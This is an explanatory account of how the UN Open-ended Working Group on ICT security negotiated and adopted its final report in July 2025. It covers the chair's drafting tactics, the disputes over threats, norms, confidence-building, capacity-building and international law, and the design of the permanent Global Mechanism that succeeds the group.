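# The final report of the UN Open-ended Working Group on ICT security, July 2025

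## How the working group reached its final week and adopted a report

On 11 July 2025 a working group open to all 193 UN member states adopted by consensus its final report on the security of information and communications technologies (ICTs), the UN's term for what most people call cyber. The adoption ended almost five years of talks. It also completed the design of the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN body to succeed the temporary groups that had handled the subject since 2004. The advocacy organisation Global Partners Digital, in *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025), called the outcome a major achievement and wrote that consensus had been "far from certain". Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and China and the United States all took part in the final week, and any of them could have blocked the report.

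The adopted document, published as the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025, A/80/257), has two parts. A procedural report of 19 paragraphs records dates, meetings and officers. An annex contains the substance. It reproduces the text that the chair presented to the meeting on the last morning, and includes its own annex on the new body, the Global Mechanism. The main text still calls this body "the future permanent mechanism" because states settled its name only in the last days.

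### The earlier groups and the framework

The General Assembly first took up ICT security in 1998. From 2004 it set up six Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), in which a limited number of states took part. Four of the six agreed on substantive reports, in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how the talks split into two processes in December 2018. The Assembly voted 138 to 12 to create the sixth GGE and, separately, 119 to 46 to create the first open-ended working group, meaning one that any state may join. Both groups reported by consensus in 2021, but following two processes on the same subject for over two years had been hardest on small delegations.

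Together these groups built up what UN documents call a "cumulative and evolving framework" for responsible state behaviour. States discuss it under five headings, known as pillars:

- existing and potential threats;
- eleven voluntary, non-binding norms of state conduct;
- international law, and above all the UN Charter, which states agree applies to their use of ICTs;
- confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps such as exchanging contacts so that one government does not misread another;
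- capacity-building, meaning help with skills, institutions and tools for states that lack them.

The General Assembly has called on states to be guided by the reports in their use of ICTs. The norms are not legally binding. States must follow international law, but they disagree about how it applies to ICTs.

Russia, China and sixteen other states proposed the second working group, which finished in 2025, while the first was still sitting. The draft resolution passed the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, by 104 votes to 50 with 20 abstentions, and the Assembly adopted it as resolution 75/240 on 31 December 2020. The Assembly asked the group, "as a priority", to further develop the rules, norms and principles of responsible behaviour and ways to implement them and, if necessary, to change them or add new ones. The group was also to study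 threats, international law, confidence-building and capacity-building, establish "regular institutional dialogue" under UN auspices, and deliver annual progress reports and a final report. The wording on norms accommodated both states that wanted to carry out existing commitments and states that wanted to write new ones, and the two camps argued over the balance until the last week.

The group also had to act by consensus, which at the UN means that a text passes when no state objects. None of the 193 governments had to agree with every paragraph, but any of them could block the report by objecting. The group otherwise worked under the rules of the Assembly's main committees, which allow a vote to break a deadlock, but its mandate ruled out voting.

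The group elected Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador to the UN, as chair in June 2021. It then failed to agree on a programme of work because states disagreed over which companies, non-governmental organisations and academics could attend. Gafoor's compromise passed only on 22 April 2022, under a silence procedure, in which a proposal stands unless someone objects before a deadline.

After that, the group produced a consensus report every summer. Gafoor described the sequence to delegates on the final morning, according to the machine-made transcript (United Nations, 2025). In the first annual progress report, in 2022, states agreed in principle on a global directory of contact points for ICT incidents. In the second, in 2023, they worked out the directory's elements and the first guiding principles for a permanent body. The third, in 2024, contained an initial list of global confidence-building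 measures and, in Annex C, most of that body's constitution. By July 2025, more than 115 states had joined the directory. Gafoor preferred small steps throughout that nobody had strong reason to block, and each step became agreed language for the next report.

### Two plans for a successor

Resolution 75/240 left open what form the regular dialogue should take. In 2020, France and a group of partners had proposed a Programme of Action, a standing UN platform that would mainly help states implement the existing framework. Russia and its partners preferred to continue with the working group's model, at first through another fixed-term body and later through a permanent working group that could take decisions. The dispute was also about purpose, since many supporters of the French plan wanted implementation first, while Russia and states close to it wanted to keep developing norms and leave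 open the possibility of legally binding obligations. States did not divide neatly into two camps. Egypt and Argentina supported the Programme of Action early on, and many delegations avoided both labels and picked features from each plan.

In December 2022 the General Assembly adopted both sides' resolutions on the same day. The French text, which passed by 156 votes to 7, commissioned a report on how a Programme of Action might work and, according to Dominioni and Persi Paoli, decided on a separate conference in 2026 to establish it. The Russian text, which passed by 112 to 52, called for states to work out all such proposals inside the working group and by consensus. With 193 members, at least 75 states must have voted for both. This suggests that many members cared more about having a successor than about which model won. Adopting both texts also raised the prospect of two rival processes,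 as in 2018.

The camps came together in large part because they feared a second split. In the 2023 report, states agreed that the successor would be a "single-track, State-led, permanent mechanism" reporting to the First Committee. A UN report compiling the views of about 40 states then gave delegations common headings to argue under, and Gafoor asked them about functions and structure, which drew attention away from the competing names.

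Annex C of the 2024 report was the result. Even its working title was a compromise: the "Open-Ended Action-Oriented Permanent Mechanism" took its first adjective from the working group and its second from the Programme of Action. States agreed there that the body would be a subsidiary of the General Assembly, hold its formal meetings in New York, have the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs as its secretariat, and open with an organisational session in early 2026. They fixed the length of its negotiating and review cycles. They also agreed that it would take all its decisions by consensus. This last point probably did more than any other to make agreement possible in 2025, since no government had to fear that the body it was creating would later outvote it. (Iran still asked, on the last Thursday, for the final report to repeat the rule.)

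States had left three matters until the final year because they were the hardest: the name of the future permanent mechanism, the number and subjects of its subgroups for detailed work (dedicated thematic groups), and the terms on which outside organisations could take part.

### From the zero draft to the last night

The working group met in December 2024 and February 2025 before its eleventh and last session, from 7 to 11 July. Gafoor circulated a zero draft of the final report on 23 May, heard first reactions at online meetings on 2 and 16 June, and sent out a revision, Rev.1, on 25 June. CADE's *OEWG Chair releases Zero Draft and Rev 1 of the Final Report*, a comparison of the two versions by a digital-policy project, shows that much of the revision softened the language, changing "welcomed" to "noted" in one place and "adopt" to "continue discussing" in another. A few passages grew stronger,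 but the general shift toward softer language was established before the session opened in New York.

The first reading began on Monday 7 July. Gafoor took the sections of Rev.1 in pairs and set aside time from Tuesday to discuss the permanent body. He had asked delegations in advance to drop general statements, and he had a timer put on the screen. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Opening of the session* (2025), he also told them that restating national positions would not produce convergence and that he wanted text that could bridge their differences. Many states saved time by speaking through groups. The European Union's delegate opened on behalf of 37 countries, a fifth of the membership, and promised to use less than that share of the time.

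The UN was saving money, so the group had to give up one of its meetings that week and could not sit late on Friday. Earlier UN negotiations had often run into the night, but Gafoor warned that this one would end at 6 pm, when the microphones would be turned off.

Late on Wednesday 9 July, the Chair sent out Rev.2, which he had cut from about 45 pages to 28. According to the United Nations transcript, he said on Thursday morning that many delegations had asked for a shorter text. When several wanted deleted passages back, he added that other delegations had raised specific objections with him and that restoring the passages might prevent consensus. He had removed one of the three thematic groups proposed in Rev.1 after what he called "very strong red line objections".

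The consensus rule therefore shaped the drafting well before the final call for objections. A passage could be cut if one state prepared to block the report cared enough to fight it, however many others wanted to keep it, so the rule favoured deletion. Gafoor softened the losses by asking states to read the final report together with the three annual reports, which remained agreed whatever the new text left out. A delegation that had lost a paragraph could often point to an older version of it. This helped less when a proposal was new, as the African and Arab groups said on Thursday.

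That morning Egypt's delegate asked whether the chair intended to move to informal or closed talks, since the microphones were due to go off at 6 pm the next day. Delegations can trade wording in such talks without committing themselves in public, and Egypt thought this would be very useful at this stage. Gafoor called the question "pertinent but premature". He replied that more than a day was left and that in its first year the group had adopted its report at 11 on a Friday morning. He kept the talks in open session and continued to draft the text himself.

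The chair negotiated privately with one delegation at a time, in the corridors "over coffee, over sandwiches", as he put it. He alone then turned what he had heard into text. This was quick and avoided a line-by-line drafting session, which 193 states could hardly have finished in a day. It also gave him great discretion to decide which objections were fatal, and delegations outside those conversations had to trust his judgement. Pakistan said that afternoon that it regretted he had not involved interested delegations more in informal consultations, though it accepted Rev.2 as a basis.

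The second reading continued through Thursday afternoon with about 22 speakers on the list. By then Gafoor wanted only "surgical" comments, and he preferred changes that delegations had already checked with likely opponents. Some requests were very small. South Korea asked him to strike "could potentially" from a sentence on cybercrime, but the words stayed. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) records that, at the close, he promised a conference room paper, the form in which a UN meeting formally considers a text, by 9 pm and set its adoption for 10 the next morning. He added that states could explain for the record why they were joining consensus.

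### The last morning

The paper, CRP.1, came out overnight, much later than promised. In his covering letter, Gafoor (2025) described the path to consensus as "extremely narrow" and asked all delegations not to request further changes, because one request could set off a cycle of amendments and unravel the text.

He opened Friday's meeting with the same argument at greater length. He said he had made few changes to Rev.2, and only those he judged necessary to get the report adopted. He would not open the paper to negotiation, because any request for an amendment would meet a counter-request. He said everyone would find something in it to regret, and that it was now up to them whether there was consensus.

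The argument was persuasive because each state held a veto. If a delegation had asked to restore a deleted sentence, whoever had insisted on its removal would have objected or demanded another deletion in return, perhaps of something the first delegation had won. Every state's gains depended on the others leaving the text alone. On Monday a state might still have made such a request and withdrawn it later, but by Friday there was no night session left in which to repair the damage, and the group's mandate ended with the meeting. Failure would have left the successor's remaining rules unsettled and made a return to competing resolutions in the General Assembly more likely. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, had told the opening meeting that "there is no disagreement" on the need for a smooth passage to a single permanent body.

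Gafoor had also left time to deal with an objection, though he did not advertise this. The group had to finish by 6 pm, but he had scheduled the adoption for the morning. No state tested his refusal to reopen the text, so it is impossible to know how he would have used the afternoon.

India and Vanuatu were among the three delegations that spoke before the decision. India said that the paper could have included many more elements, but that it would support the text in the interest of consensus. It also wanted the new body to keep deciding by consensus. Vanuatu was sad that references to papers it had backed had been removed. Its delegate told Gafoor that he had heard the chair's remarks about a fine balance, and that Vanuatu was ready to adopt the text as presented.

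Tunisia's statement for the Arab Group was the hardest of the three to interpret. The Tunisian delegate objected to the treatment of international law, complained that the capacity-building provisions were weak, and spoke of proposing amendments to two paragraphs of the annex on the new body. This might have reopened the text in other circumstances, but the group directed its proposals to the future mechanism. The delegate ended with the assurance Gafoor needed, saying that the Arab Group had reservations but joined the consensus.

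Gafoor thanked Tunisia and saw no more requests for the floor. He assured delegations that they could all make their statements afterwards, and asked whether the working group wished to adopt the draft in CRP.1. Nobody objected. He said he took the applause that followed as "collective relief".

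## What the report says on threats, norms, confidence-building and capacity-building

The annex that states adopted on 11 July, printed in the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), has a section for each pillar that summarises the discussions and then gives recommendations. Some passages of the summaries record what "States" as a whole noted or reaffirmed. Others record proposals made "with varying levels of support from States", which do not commit any state. Germany welcomed the clearer distinction between the two in Rev.2, and the Netherlands was glad that the main paragraphs on norms were no longer presented as only proposals. Only the recommendations call for action. There are fourteen on the four subjects covered here, and eight of them are for states to continue discussing something.

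### Threats

The report covers threats in paragraphs 14 to 30. Its only recommendation on them, in paragraph 30, is that states continue to discuss threats and possible joint measures in the successor body, so states argued in July almost entirely about how to describe the threats. France said on Thursday that it cared about the wording because the report would guide the discussions that followed.

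In paragraph 15, states noted that the use of ICTs in conflicts already affects civilians as well as armed forces. Earlier drafts had also promoted the use of ICTs for "exclusively" peaceful purposes. Digital Watch's comparison of the drafts, *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*, lists Iran, Pakistan, Indonesia, Cuba and China among the defenders of that word. They feared that weaker language would seem to legitimise force in cyberspace. The United States, Italy, El Salvador and Brazil replied that states were already using ICTs in conflicts and that it was more useful to insist on the law. Gafoor removed "exclusively" in Rev.2. On Thursday, Canada and Israel wanted to replace the reference to peaceful purposes with one to international law. Switzerland wanted to include both, and the adopted sentence does. The defenders of "exclusively" still lost a substantive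 point, because the sentence no longer implies that every military use of ICTs is wrong.

In paragraph 16, states noted that criminal activity could become serious enough to disrupt governments and "could potentially impact international peace and security". The cautious wording reflects a dispute about whether crime fell within the group's mandate. The EU, the United States, Brazil and others argued that some governments shelter criminals or use their tools, so crime and state conduct overlap. Russia, China, Iran, Cuba and Belarus wanted to leave crime to the UN's separate cybercrime committee. Switzerland asked Gafoor to restore a mention of the blurred line between crime and state conduct and called its absence negligent, but he did not restore it.

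The same hedge appears in paragraph 24, on cryptocurrency theft and the use of cryptocurrency to finance malicious activity. According to Japan, Rev.1 had said outright that these activities affect international peace and security. Japan and Canada objected when Rev.2 said only that they could. Russia and Iran had argued that the subject lay outside the mandate, so keeping any mention of it was a compromise.

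The report deals more fully with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Paragraph 24 sets out a fairly full programme for pursuing the criminals, targeting their software and cutting off their money. Many states had wanted a separate paragraph on ransomware but did not get one. Gafoor also cut a call for a "human-centric" approach, meaning attention to the people an attack harms. The Netherlands thought this approach essential to understanding how attacks affect different groups.

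El Salvador gave the most detailed list of what had been lost from the text, in the UN General Assembly's *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025). It regretted the loss of the zero draft's language on the combined use of ICTs and conventional weapons, the loss of its clearer account of how crime can threaten international security, and the cut to the ransomware passage. Finally, it objected to Gafoor's removal of a list of sectors (health, maritime, aviation, finance, energy and water) from paragraph 17, on critical infrastructure, and pointed out that states had agreed this language in 2024. Russia had opposed naming sectors because a list might suggest that one definition fitted every country, and Ghana and Fiji had stressed that each state decides for itself what is critical.

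The adopted paragraph mentions incidents "that target specific sectors" without naming any. It adds the need to protect infrastructure that serves several countries. Because the 2024 report still stands, deleting the sector names weakened the paragraph's emphasis more than its substance.

China secured a more consequential deletion in the same paragraph. On Thursday morning it asked Gafoor to remove the last sentence of Rev.2's paragraph 17. According to the UN transcript, its delegate did not read the sentence out, but said that anyone who had heard his exchange with the United States in February would understand its importance, and that he could hardly report back to his capital with it in the text. That afternoon the United States welcomed new text in paragraph 17 about a threat it had raised at several sessions. Digital Watch records that the United States had been pressing the issue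 of pre-positioning (planting malicious software in another country's infrastructure for later use) and that lack of consensus kept it out of the report. The sentence was therefore very probably about pre-positioning. The adopted paragraph does not mention it, so Gafoor seems to have removed the sentence overnight.

Paragraph 25 covers the market in commercial intrusion tools, products that let buyers break into phones and computers. States expressed concern that easy access to these tools increases the opportunity for malicious use, and stressed that the threat would grow "without meaningful action". They also stressed that buyers could use the tools lawfully, and that measures against the threat should not keep developing countries from obtaining ICT tools for lawful purposes. The Rev.2 draft had also mentioned safeguards and oversight, both in this paragraph and in paragraph 34(f) on norms.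 South Africa, Australia, Pakistan and France supported such measures, and Pakistan wanted the work on them to take place within the UN. On Thursday morning Iran asked for both references to be deleted, saying the group had never properly discussed the measures, and neither reference is in the adopted text.

That leaves consistency with international law as the only limit. According to the UN transcript, a speaker from an outside organisation had proposed more exact limits, the human-rights tests of necessity, legality and proportionality. Without such tests, and while states disagree on how international law applies to ICTs, a government that buys spyware can easily claim to meet the condition. China did win one change in this area. It had complained that Rev.1 treated only non-state actors as a danger, and paragraph 34(f) now covers states too.

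Several governments thought the whole section reflected other countries' worries. The African Group saw too much emphasis on critical infrastructure. Burkina Faso wanted to add attacks on mobile money, which many of its people rely on, and Pakistan asked repeatedly for a mention of disinformation and fake news. The nearest equivalent is paragraph 22, on covert information campaigns by states. It mentions countries "in transitional phases or emerging from armed conflicts", a concern of the African Group. Iran complained that the section covered the security of ICTs but neglected security in their use, including the responsibilities of companies whose platforms operate across borders. It proposed a list of every threat that states had raised since 2021, but the adopted text does not provide for one.

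### Artificial intelligence in paragraph 26

Nearly everything the report says about AI is in paragraph 26, which also covers quantum computing. The paragraph begins by repeating the 2024 report's statement that technologies are "neutral in and of themselves". States then noted that new technologies expand opportunities for development and could create vulnerabilities as well as security solutions.

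The sentence on language models is firmer, describing a change that has already happened rather than one that "could potentially" happen. According to the report, these and other generative models "have also reduced barriers to entry" for malicious activity, including through AI-generated malware and deepfakes (convincing fake images, sound or video). But the sentence begins "It was also noted", while most of the paragraph uses "States", so it is unclear how many governments shared the view.

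States also underscored the need to secure AI systems and the data used to train them. An AI system can be the target of an attack as well as a tool for one, since someone who tampers with its training data may change how it behaves. Colombia had noted on Thursday that Rev.2 was missing a passage on the security of AI systems, so Gafoor may have restored it overnight. The paragraph ends with a call to develop and prepare to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption that a future quantum computer could not break. El Salvador had proposed this with support from Canada, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, while Russia considered it premature.

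*Existing and potential threats* (Persi Paoli, Rafiq and Igwe, 2026) traces AI's quick entry into the talks to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The first annual report had referred only to "new and emerging technologies". In the following cycle, delegations raised the use of language models for crime and misinformation, the risks of autonomous decision-making and the effects of biased training data. China, Russia and a group represented by Nicaragua objected that the working group was straying into the work of other UN bodies. Paragraph 26 mentions neither autonomous decision-making nor bias. It describes AI mainly as a tool that makes human attackers more capable and as a system that needs protection.

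By 2025 the United States was also arguing that the topic fell outside the group's mandate. On Thursday it asked Gafoor to remove the additional language on AI and deepfakes as "unnecessary and out of scope", according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. Earlier in the week the United States and Israel had warned that too much attention to risks could overshadow the opportunities. The EU had a narrower concern, that the group might duplicate work on AI elsewhere. Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand, the African Group and others wanted the text to mention the risks, and Indonesia and Mauritius said that people were already misusing these technologies. Gafoor shortened the paragraph but kept the references to malware and deepfakes.

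The UN General Assembly's compendium records two objections to the outcome. Cuba stated that there was no common understanding on the supposed neutrality of ICTs, and it had told the meeting on Thursday that the phrase had entered the 2024 report without prior discussion. Russia regretted attempts to "split" the agenda into supposedly independent topics, among them AI, quantum computing, ransomware and undersea cables, and claimed that the aim was to increase technological inequality between states. Russia did not explain how separate discussion would have that effect, but its point has some practical force for small delegations, which cannot send an expert to every specialised debate. However, rules written for ICTs in general may miss problems specific to AI, such as the tampering with training data that paragraph 26 implies, and none of the fourteen recommendations mentions AI.

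### Norms and the Voluntary Checklist

Paragraphs 31 to 38 deal with the eleven voluntary norms. Much of paragraph 34 expands on a few of them. It includes advice on how to ask another state for help after an attack on critical infrastructure and encourages manufacturers to put product security ahead of a quick launch. States disagreed about whether to concentrate on carrying out these norms or also write new ones.

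Rev.1 had given new norms a prominent place and would have had the UN Secretariat compile a list of proposals for them. According to Digital Watch's summary of the first reading on 8 July, France and the United States asked for these passages to be deleted. The United States considered that the draft neglected four years of discussion on implementation. Russia and Iran cited the group's mandate, which puts the further development of norms first. Singapore and Indonesia took a middle position, saying that states could implement existing norms and develop new ones at the same time. Singapore added that experience with the existing norms would show which new ones states needed.

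The compromise closely resembles Singapore's position. Gafoor dropped the list, to Egypt's regret, and the recommendations do not mention new norms. Digital Watch reports that he significantly softened the language on new norms, which is true of the recommendations. But paragraph 36(d) still concludes that developing norms and implementing them are "not mutually exclusive but could take place in parallel", so both camps can quote the report in the next round.

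States that wanted the norms implemented lost more over the Voluntary Checklist of Practical Actions, which lists steps a government can take to put each norm into effect. The checklist first appeared as Annex A of the 2024 report. Rev.1 recommended adopting it and attached the full text. France called this an important step forward on 8 July, and Ireland considered the checklist an effective tool for capacity-building. Russia and Iran objected that states had not discussed it fully. In Rev.2, Gafoor removed both the annex and the recommendation.

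On Thursday, the Nicaragua-led group welcomed the removal of the checklist, while the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and others regretted it. Outside the West, Chile, Colombia, the Philippines and South Africa also wanted the checklist, and Malawi argued that countries with little capacity needed this kind of practical guidance. Ukraine said that if states were not ready even for a voluntary self-check, they were hardly ready for a binding treaty.

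To save part of the commitment, the Netherlands then asked for wording that at least showed willingness to work towards adoption. Paragraph 38 partly meets this request by recommending that states continue "discussing and updating" the checklist in the successor body "with a view to its finalization". This makes finalization the goal but sets no deadline, and "updating" allows any state to reopen the contents. Governments can use the 2024 version in the meantime, but it remains a draft.

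The removed annex contained a checklist that had been the only place in the report with all eleven norms. The United States noticed this and asked for references to two earlier UN documents as a substitute. The adopted text refers to both, but it prints only five of the norms in full, in its footnotes.

France, Germany and Finland regretted another deletion, that of a sentence in Rev.1 saying that conduct inconsistent with the framework undermines international peace and security. Colombia proposed saying instead that conduct consistent with the framework fosters peace. Gafoor adopted neither wording, but states agreed in paragraph 30 that observing the framework "remains fundamental" to dealing with threats.

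### Confidence-building measures

Paragraphs 47 to 52 cover confidence-building, which had already produced the group's most practical result, the Global Points of Contact Directory. The UN launched the directory on 9 May 2024, and each participating state names both diplomatic and technical contacts. Every six months, the UN Secretariat runs a "ping" test to check that it can reach them. In paragraph 49, the group encourages states to take part in the tests and asks those that have not named a contact to do so.

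The group had also practised using the directory in simulation exercises, which Gafoor held with several UN bodies on four days in March 2025. One aim was to help officials understand the difference between the diplomatic and technical roles. The United States regretted that Rev.2 gave a weaker account of these exercises, but in paragraph 50 the group asks the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs to hold them regularly, with participation in person or online. Burkina Faso told the meeting that language and technical barriers had made the directory harder to use, which suggests why practice matters.

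A template for messages between contacts might help with such barriers, and the Secretariat circulated one in April 2025. Thailand wanted it to indicate how urgent and how confidential a request was, Qatar and South Korea wanted it to stay flexible and voluntary, and the Netherlands preferred to leave it out of the report. States noted the template in paragraph 47(e) and agreed in paragraph 51 to continue discussing it as a voluntary tool, so Digital Watch's conclusion that it "was not retained" is true only in the sense that states did not adopt it as a standard. They added that flexibility mattered most in urgent situations, when filling in a form could delay a warning.

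Most Western states wanted no new confidence-building measures until governments had implemented the eight that the group agreed in 2024. Iran still pressed for a ninth, on unhindered access to the market for secure ICT products. Brazil and El Salvador supported keeping a reference to it. The United States, the Netherlands, Australia and New Zealand opposed it, and Switzerland suggested putting access to tools under capacity-building, where states could supply them voluntarily. The report does not add the measure, but in half a sentence of paragraph 47(k), states "took note" of proposals, including on access for all states to ICT security products and tools. Iran can build on that reference in the successor body.

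The report does not resolve an older disagreement over terminology. Persi Paoli and colleagues report that Cuba, Iran, Russia and Syria called for a common glossary in the group's first year, while Australia, the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom were more critical of the idea. Canada still opposed standardised terms in July 2025. Paragraph 52 only encourages states to share their national definitions, which may reveal misunderstandings but cannot resolve them.

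### Capacity-building and the question of money

All delegations supported capacity-building in principle. Developing countries wanted the UN to run programmes with reliable funding. According to Digital Watch, the United States opposed any new mechanism and any operational role for the UN, citing the UN's financial crisis. France and Canada would accept gradual steps based on proposals that were ready. Paragraphs 53 to 59 contain only the text that every side could accept.

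The firmest decision, in paragraph 56, is to establish a Global ICT Security Cooperation and Capacity-Building Portal. It will start as little more than the successor body's website. Under paragraph 53(e), it could initially also carry information about events and let states share good practice, and it could give access to the contact directory. Two larger additions remain possible: a catalogue where governments could identify their needs and find out how to apply for help, and a digital tool for implementing the norms. The United States supported this step-by-step approach because it would avoid duplicating existing tools. Egypt objected that a portal confined to supporting meetings was not a meaningful commitment to developing countries.

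States also agreed in paragraph 55 to hold regular global roundtables on capacity-building, following the first in May 2024. These bring together officials and the people who run training and assistance programmes. France, Australia and Canada wanted to link the roundtables to the new thematic group on capacity-building, and Canada wanted to avoid duplication between the two, but the paragraph does not specify a link.

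Other proposals were dropped from the text. Colombia, Switzerland, Brazil and Costa Rica asked unsuccessfully for it to again include an exercise to map existing programmes. Latvia, Vietnam and the Philippines had proposed a UN Cyber Resilience Academy within the UN's disarmament research institute. Latvia was surprised to find it missing from Rev.2, because states from Asia, Africa and Latin America had supported it. Latvia said only one state had opposed the academy, though under the consensus rule that may have been enough to block it.

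States disagreed over who should manage funding for delegates' travel. Rev.1 had provided for a UN-run sponsorship programme to bring delegates from developing countries to meetings. Canada said on 8 July that it could not accept one before it understood the full cost, and that the first estimates were much higher than those for state-run schemes. Mexico replied on 10 July that the purpose of a UN programme was neutral management, since a national sponsor's policies could exclude delegates from some countries. Paragraph 57 instead encourages support for the existing schemes. One of these, the Women in International Security and Cyberspace Fellowship, has changed who speaks at meetings. Australia reported that its fellows had delivered 24 per cent of all statements.

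The largest dispute was about a proposed UN voluntary fund to help developing countries take part in the successor body and to pay for capacity-building. The Secretariat had written an initial report on how the fund might work. On Thursday the African Group asked for concrete steps to put it into operation, the Arab Group found it strange that the draft contained no clear procedures for doing so, and Brazil argued that UN-run help would be more transparent and politically neutral. In paragraph 58, states agreed only to continue discussing the Secretariat's report. They did create a thematic group on capacity-building in the successor body, but Egypt warned when the report was adopted that the group would not fulfil its potential without adequate and predictable resources.

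## International law and the design of the permanent body

The final report does not settle whether existing international law is enough to govern states' use of ICTs, which states had argued about for years. Their disagreement also shaped the permanent body, the Global Mechanism, because some governments feared that a thematic group on law would become a forum for drafting a treaty.

### Two positions on the law

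UN reports have stated since 2013 that international law applies to states' use of ICTs. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), a chapter of the UN disarmament research institute's study of the working group, describes two approaches to how that law applies. The EU, Switzerland, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Colombia and others considered existing law sufficient and wanted to work out what it requires. Russia, Iran, Cuba, China, Pakistan, Belarus and Syria argued that the unique features of ICTs leave gaps in existing law, which states should fill with new binding rules, possibly in a treaty. Brazil, the Philippines and Egypt saw no contradiction between the two approaches, since studying existing law could show where states needed new law.

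According to Global Partners Digital, Russia and Iran stated in March 2023 that accountability for peacetime attacks, such as those on critical infrastructure, depended on a binding agreement. The organisation argued that a long treaty negotiation would instead create doubt about current obligations, which governments could exploit to escape responsibility, and that the result might weaken human rights. In the 2025 report, which neither country blocked, states accepted that ICT operations can already break international law in peacetime. This is hard to reconcile with the Russian and Iranian argument, although a government accused of a breach can still dispute what the rule means.

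States disagreed most sharply about international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how parties fight armed conflicts. Government experts had noted its main principles in 2015 (humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction), and in 2021 they noted for the first time that it applies only in armed conflict. Cuba objected that applying it to ICTs would mean tacitly accepting the prospect of armed conflict in cyberspace. The 2021 experts had anticipated this objection, adding that recalling the principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict". The International Committee of the Red Cross told the working group that all 55 African Union members held that humanitarian law applies to cyber operations in armed conflict.

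### What states reaffirmed and what Gafoor cut

In the text that the UN General Assembly published, paragraphs 39 to 46 deal with international law. States reaffirmed that:

- sovereignty gives a state jurisdiction over the ICT infrastructure on its territory;
- they must settle disputes peacefully, under Articles 2(3) and 33(1) of the UN Charter;
- they must refrain from the threat or use of force, under Article 2(4);
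- they must not intervene in one another's internal affairs, including by means of ICTs.

States also highlighted that an ICT operation that does not amount to a use of force may still breach sovereignty or the ban on intervention. The footnotes trace all these points to the Charter or to UN reports of 2021 and 2024, so states were defending points already on record. Iran had asked Gafoor to drop Article 33(1), which lists negotiation, arbitration and other peaceful means, but he kept it.

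Supporters of a treaty gained nothing new either. Paragraph 43(e) carries over language from 2024, in which states noted the possibility of additional binding obligations "if appropriate" and discussed whether the law has gaps. The recommendations do not mention such obligations. They call for further discussion, for training in international law, and for states to keep publishing their national views. More than 35 states had already published theirs, according to the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington.

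The zero draft went further, with a sentence in which states reaffirmed that an ICT operation may be a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-ICT operation that reaches that level. This test depends on the damage rather than the weapon, so an ICT operation that wrecked a power station could count as force just as bombing it would. Digital Watch lists the EU, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Australia among the sentence's supporters, and Russia, Cuba and Iran among its opponents. Gafoor removed it in Rev.1, and Switzerland asked on 10 July for it to be restored, without success. The adopted report distinguishes conduct that amounts to force from conduct that does not, but gives no test for telling them apart.

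Rev.1 also dropped a list of subjects for in-depth study. According to CADE, these included respect for territorial sovereignty, due diligence (a state's duty to act when others use its territory to cause harm) and the legal obligations of non-state actors. Iran wanted the language on non-state actors restored, arguing that if companies and other outside bodies were to play a central role in ICT security, they should have responsibilities to match.

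Rev.1 still cited several outside documents as material for later talks. One was a 2024 resolution of the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, *Protecting civilians and other protected persons and objects*. The ICRC reminded the working group that the conference brings together all states and had adopted the text by consensus. The resolution calls on states to uphold the legal protection of civilians, civilian critical infrastructure, medical and humanitarian staff and cultural property, including against ICT activities in armed conflict. Rev.1 also cited the common positions of the African Union and the EU, and two papers by states from several regions. One paper, sponsored by thirteen states, dealt with humanitarian law. The other, from nineteen states, proposed text for the final report on points where views converged. Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and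 Syria had instead proposed a UN convention.

The adopted report cites none of these documents. According to the United Nations transcript, the EU protested on Thursday that Rev.2 put the draft convention on an equal footing with the Red Cross resolution. The Nicaragua-led group wanted to remove documents that nobody had submitted to the working group and that lacked universal acceptance. By Friday both the resolution and the convention had been removed, along with the cross-regional papers whose absence Vanuatu regretted. The Stimson Center says the resolution was dropped in exchange for removing the draft convention, which fits this sequence. If so, the exchange was uneven, because a conference of all states had agreed to the resolution by consensus, while the draft convention had five sponsors.

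States can still build on the resolution elsewhere. It prepared the way for talks on ICTs, planned for 2025 and 2026, under a separate initiative on humanitarian law. The International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent lists China as a founder of that initiative, but in New York China was among the states that wanted the report to leave out the applicability of humanitarian law.

### How the critics' claims compare with the text

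In paragraph 5 of the adopted report, states "recalled and reaffirmed" that international law, and the Charter in particular, is applicable and essential to peace, security and stability in the ICT environment. They reaffirmed this in paragraph 39. Global Partners Digital and the Stimson Center wrote that Gafoor had removed this earlier consensus language, but they may have been describing Rev.2, the previous draft. El Salvador complained on Thursday that Rev.2 lacked a reference of this kind, so Gafoor may have restored it overnight. Global Partners Digital is right that the report has no strong language declaring existing law sufficient.

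The report refers briefly to humanitarian law, although Digital Watch concluded that neither it nor human rights law had found a place in the text. Paragraph 40(b)(ii) quotes the passage in which the 2021 experts noted that humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict and called for more study of how and when its principles apply to ICTs. Paragraph 42 lists it among the subjects on which states "expressed views, without prejudice to their positions". States thus recorded the experts' finding and their own discussion of the subject, but did not affirm in their own words that humanitarian law applies. The finding still has some weight, because states reaffirmed the experts' whole 2021 report in paragraph 5.

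Digital Watch is nearly right about human rights law. The term does not appear, and the section mentions "respect for human rights and fundamental freedoms" only in a list of possible discussion topics quoted from 2022. The expert reports of 2013 and 2015, which still apply, listed respect for human rights among states' obligations. But according to the United Nations transcript, a speaker from an outside organisation warned that without explicit references the draft was a "less secure foundation" than the previous working group's report.

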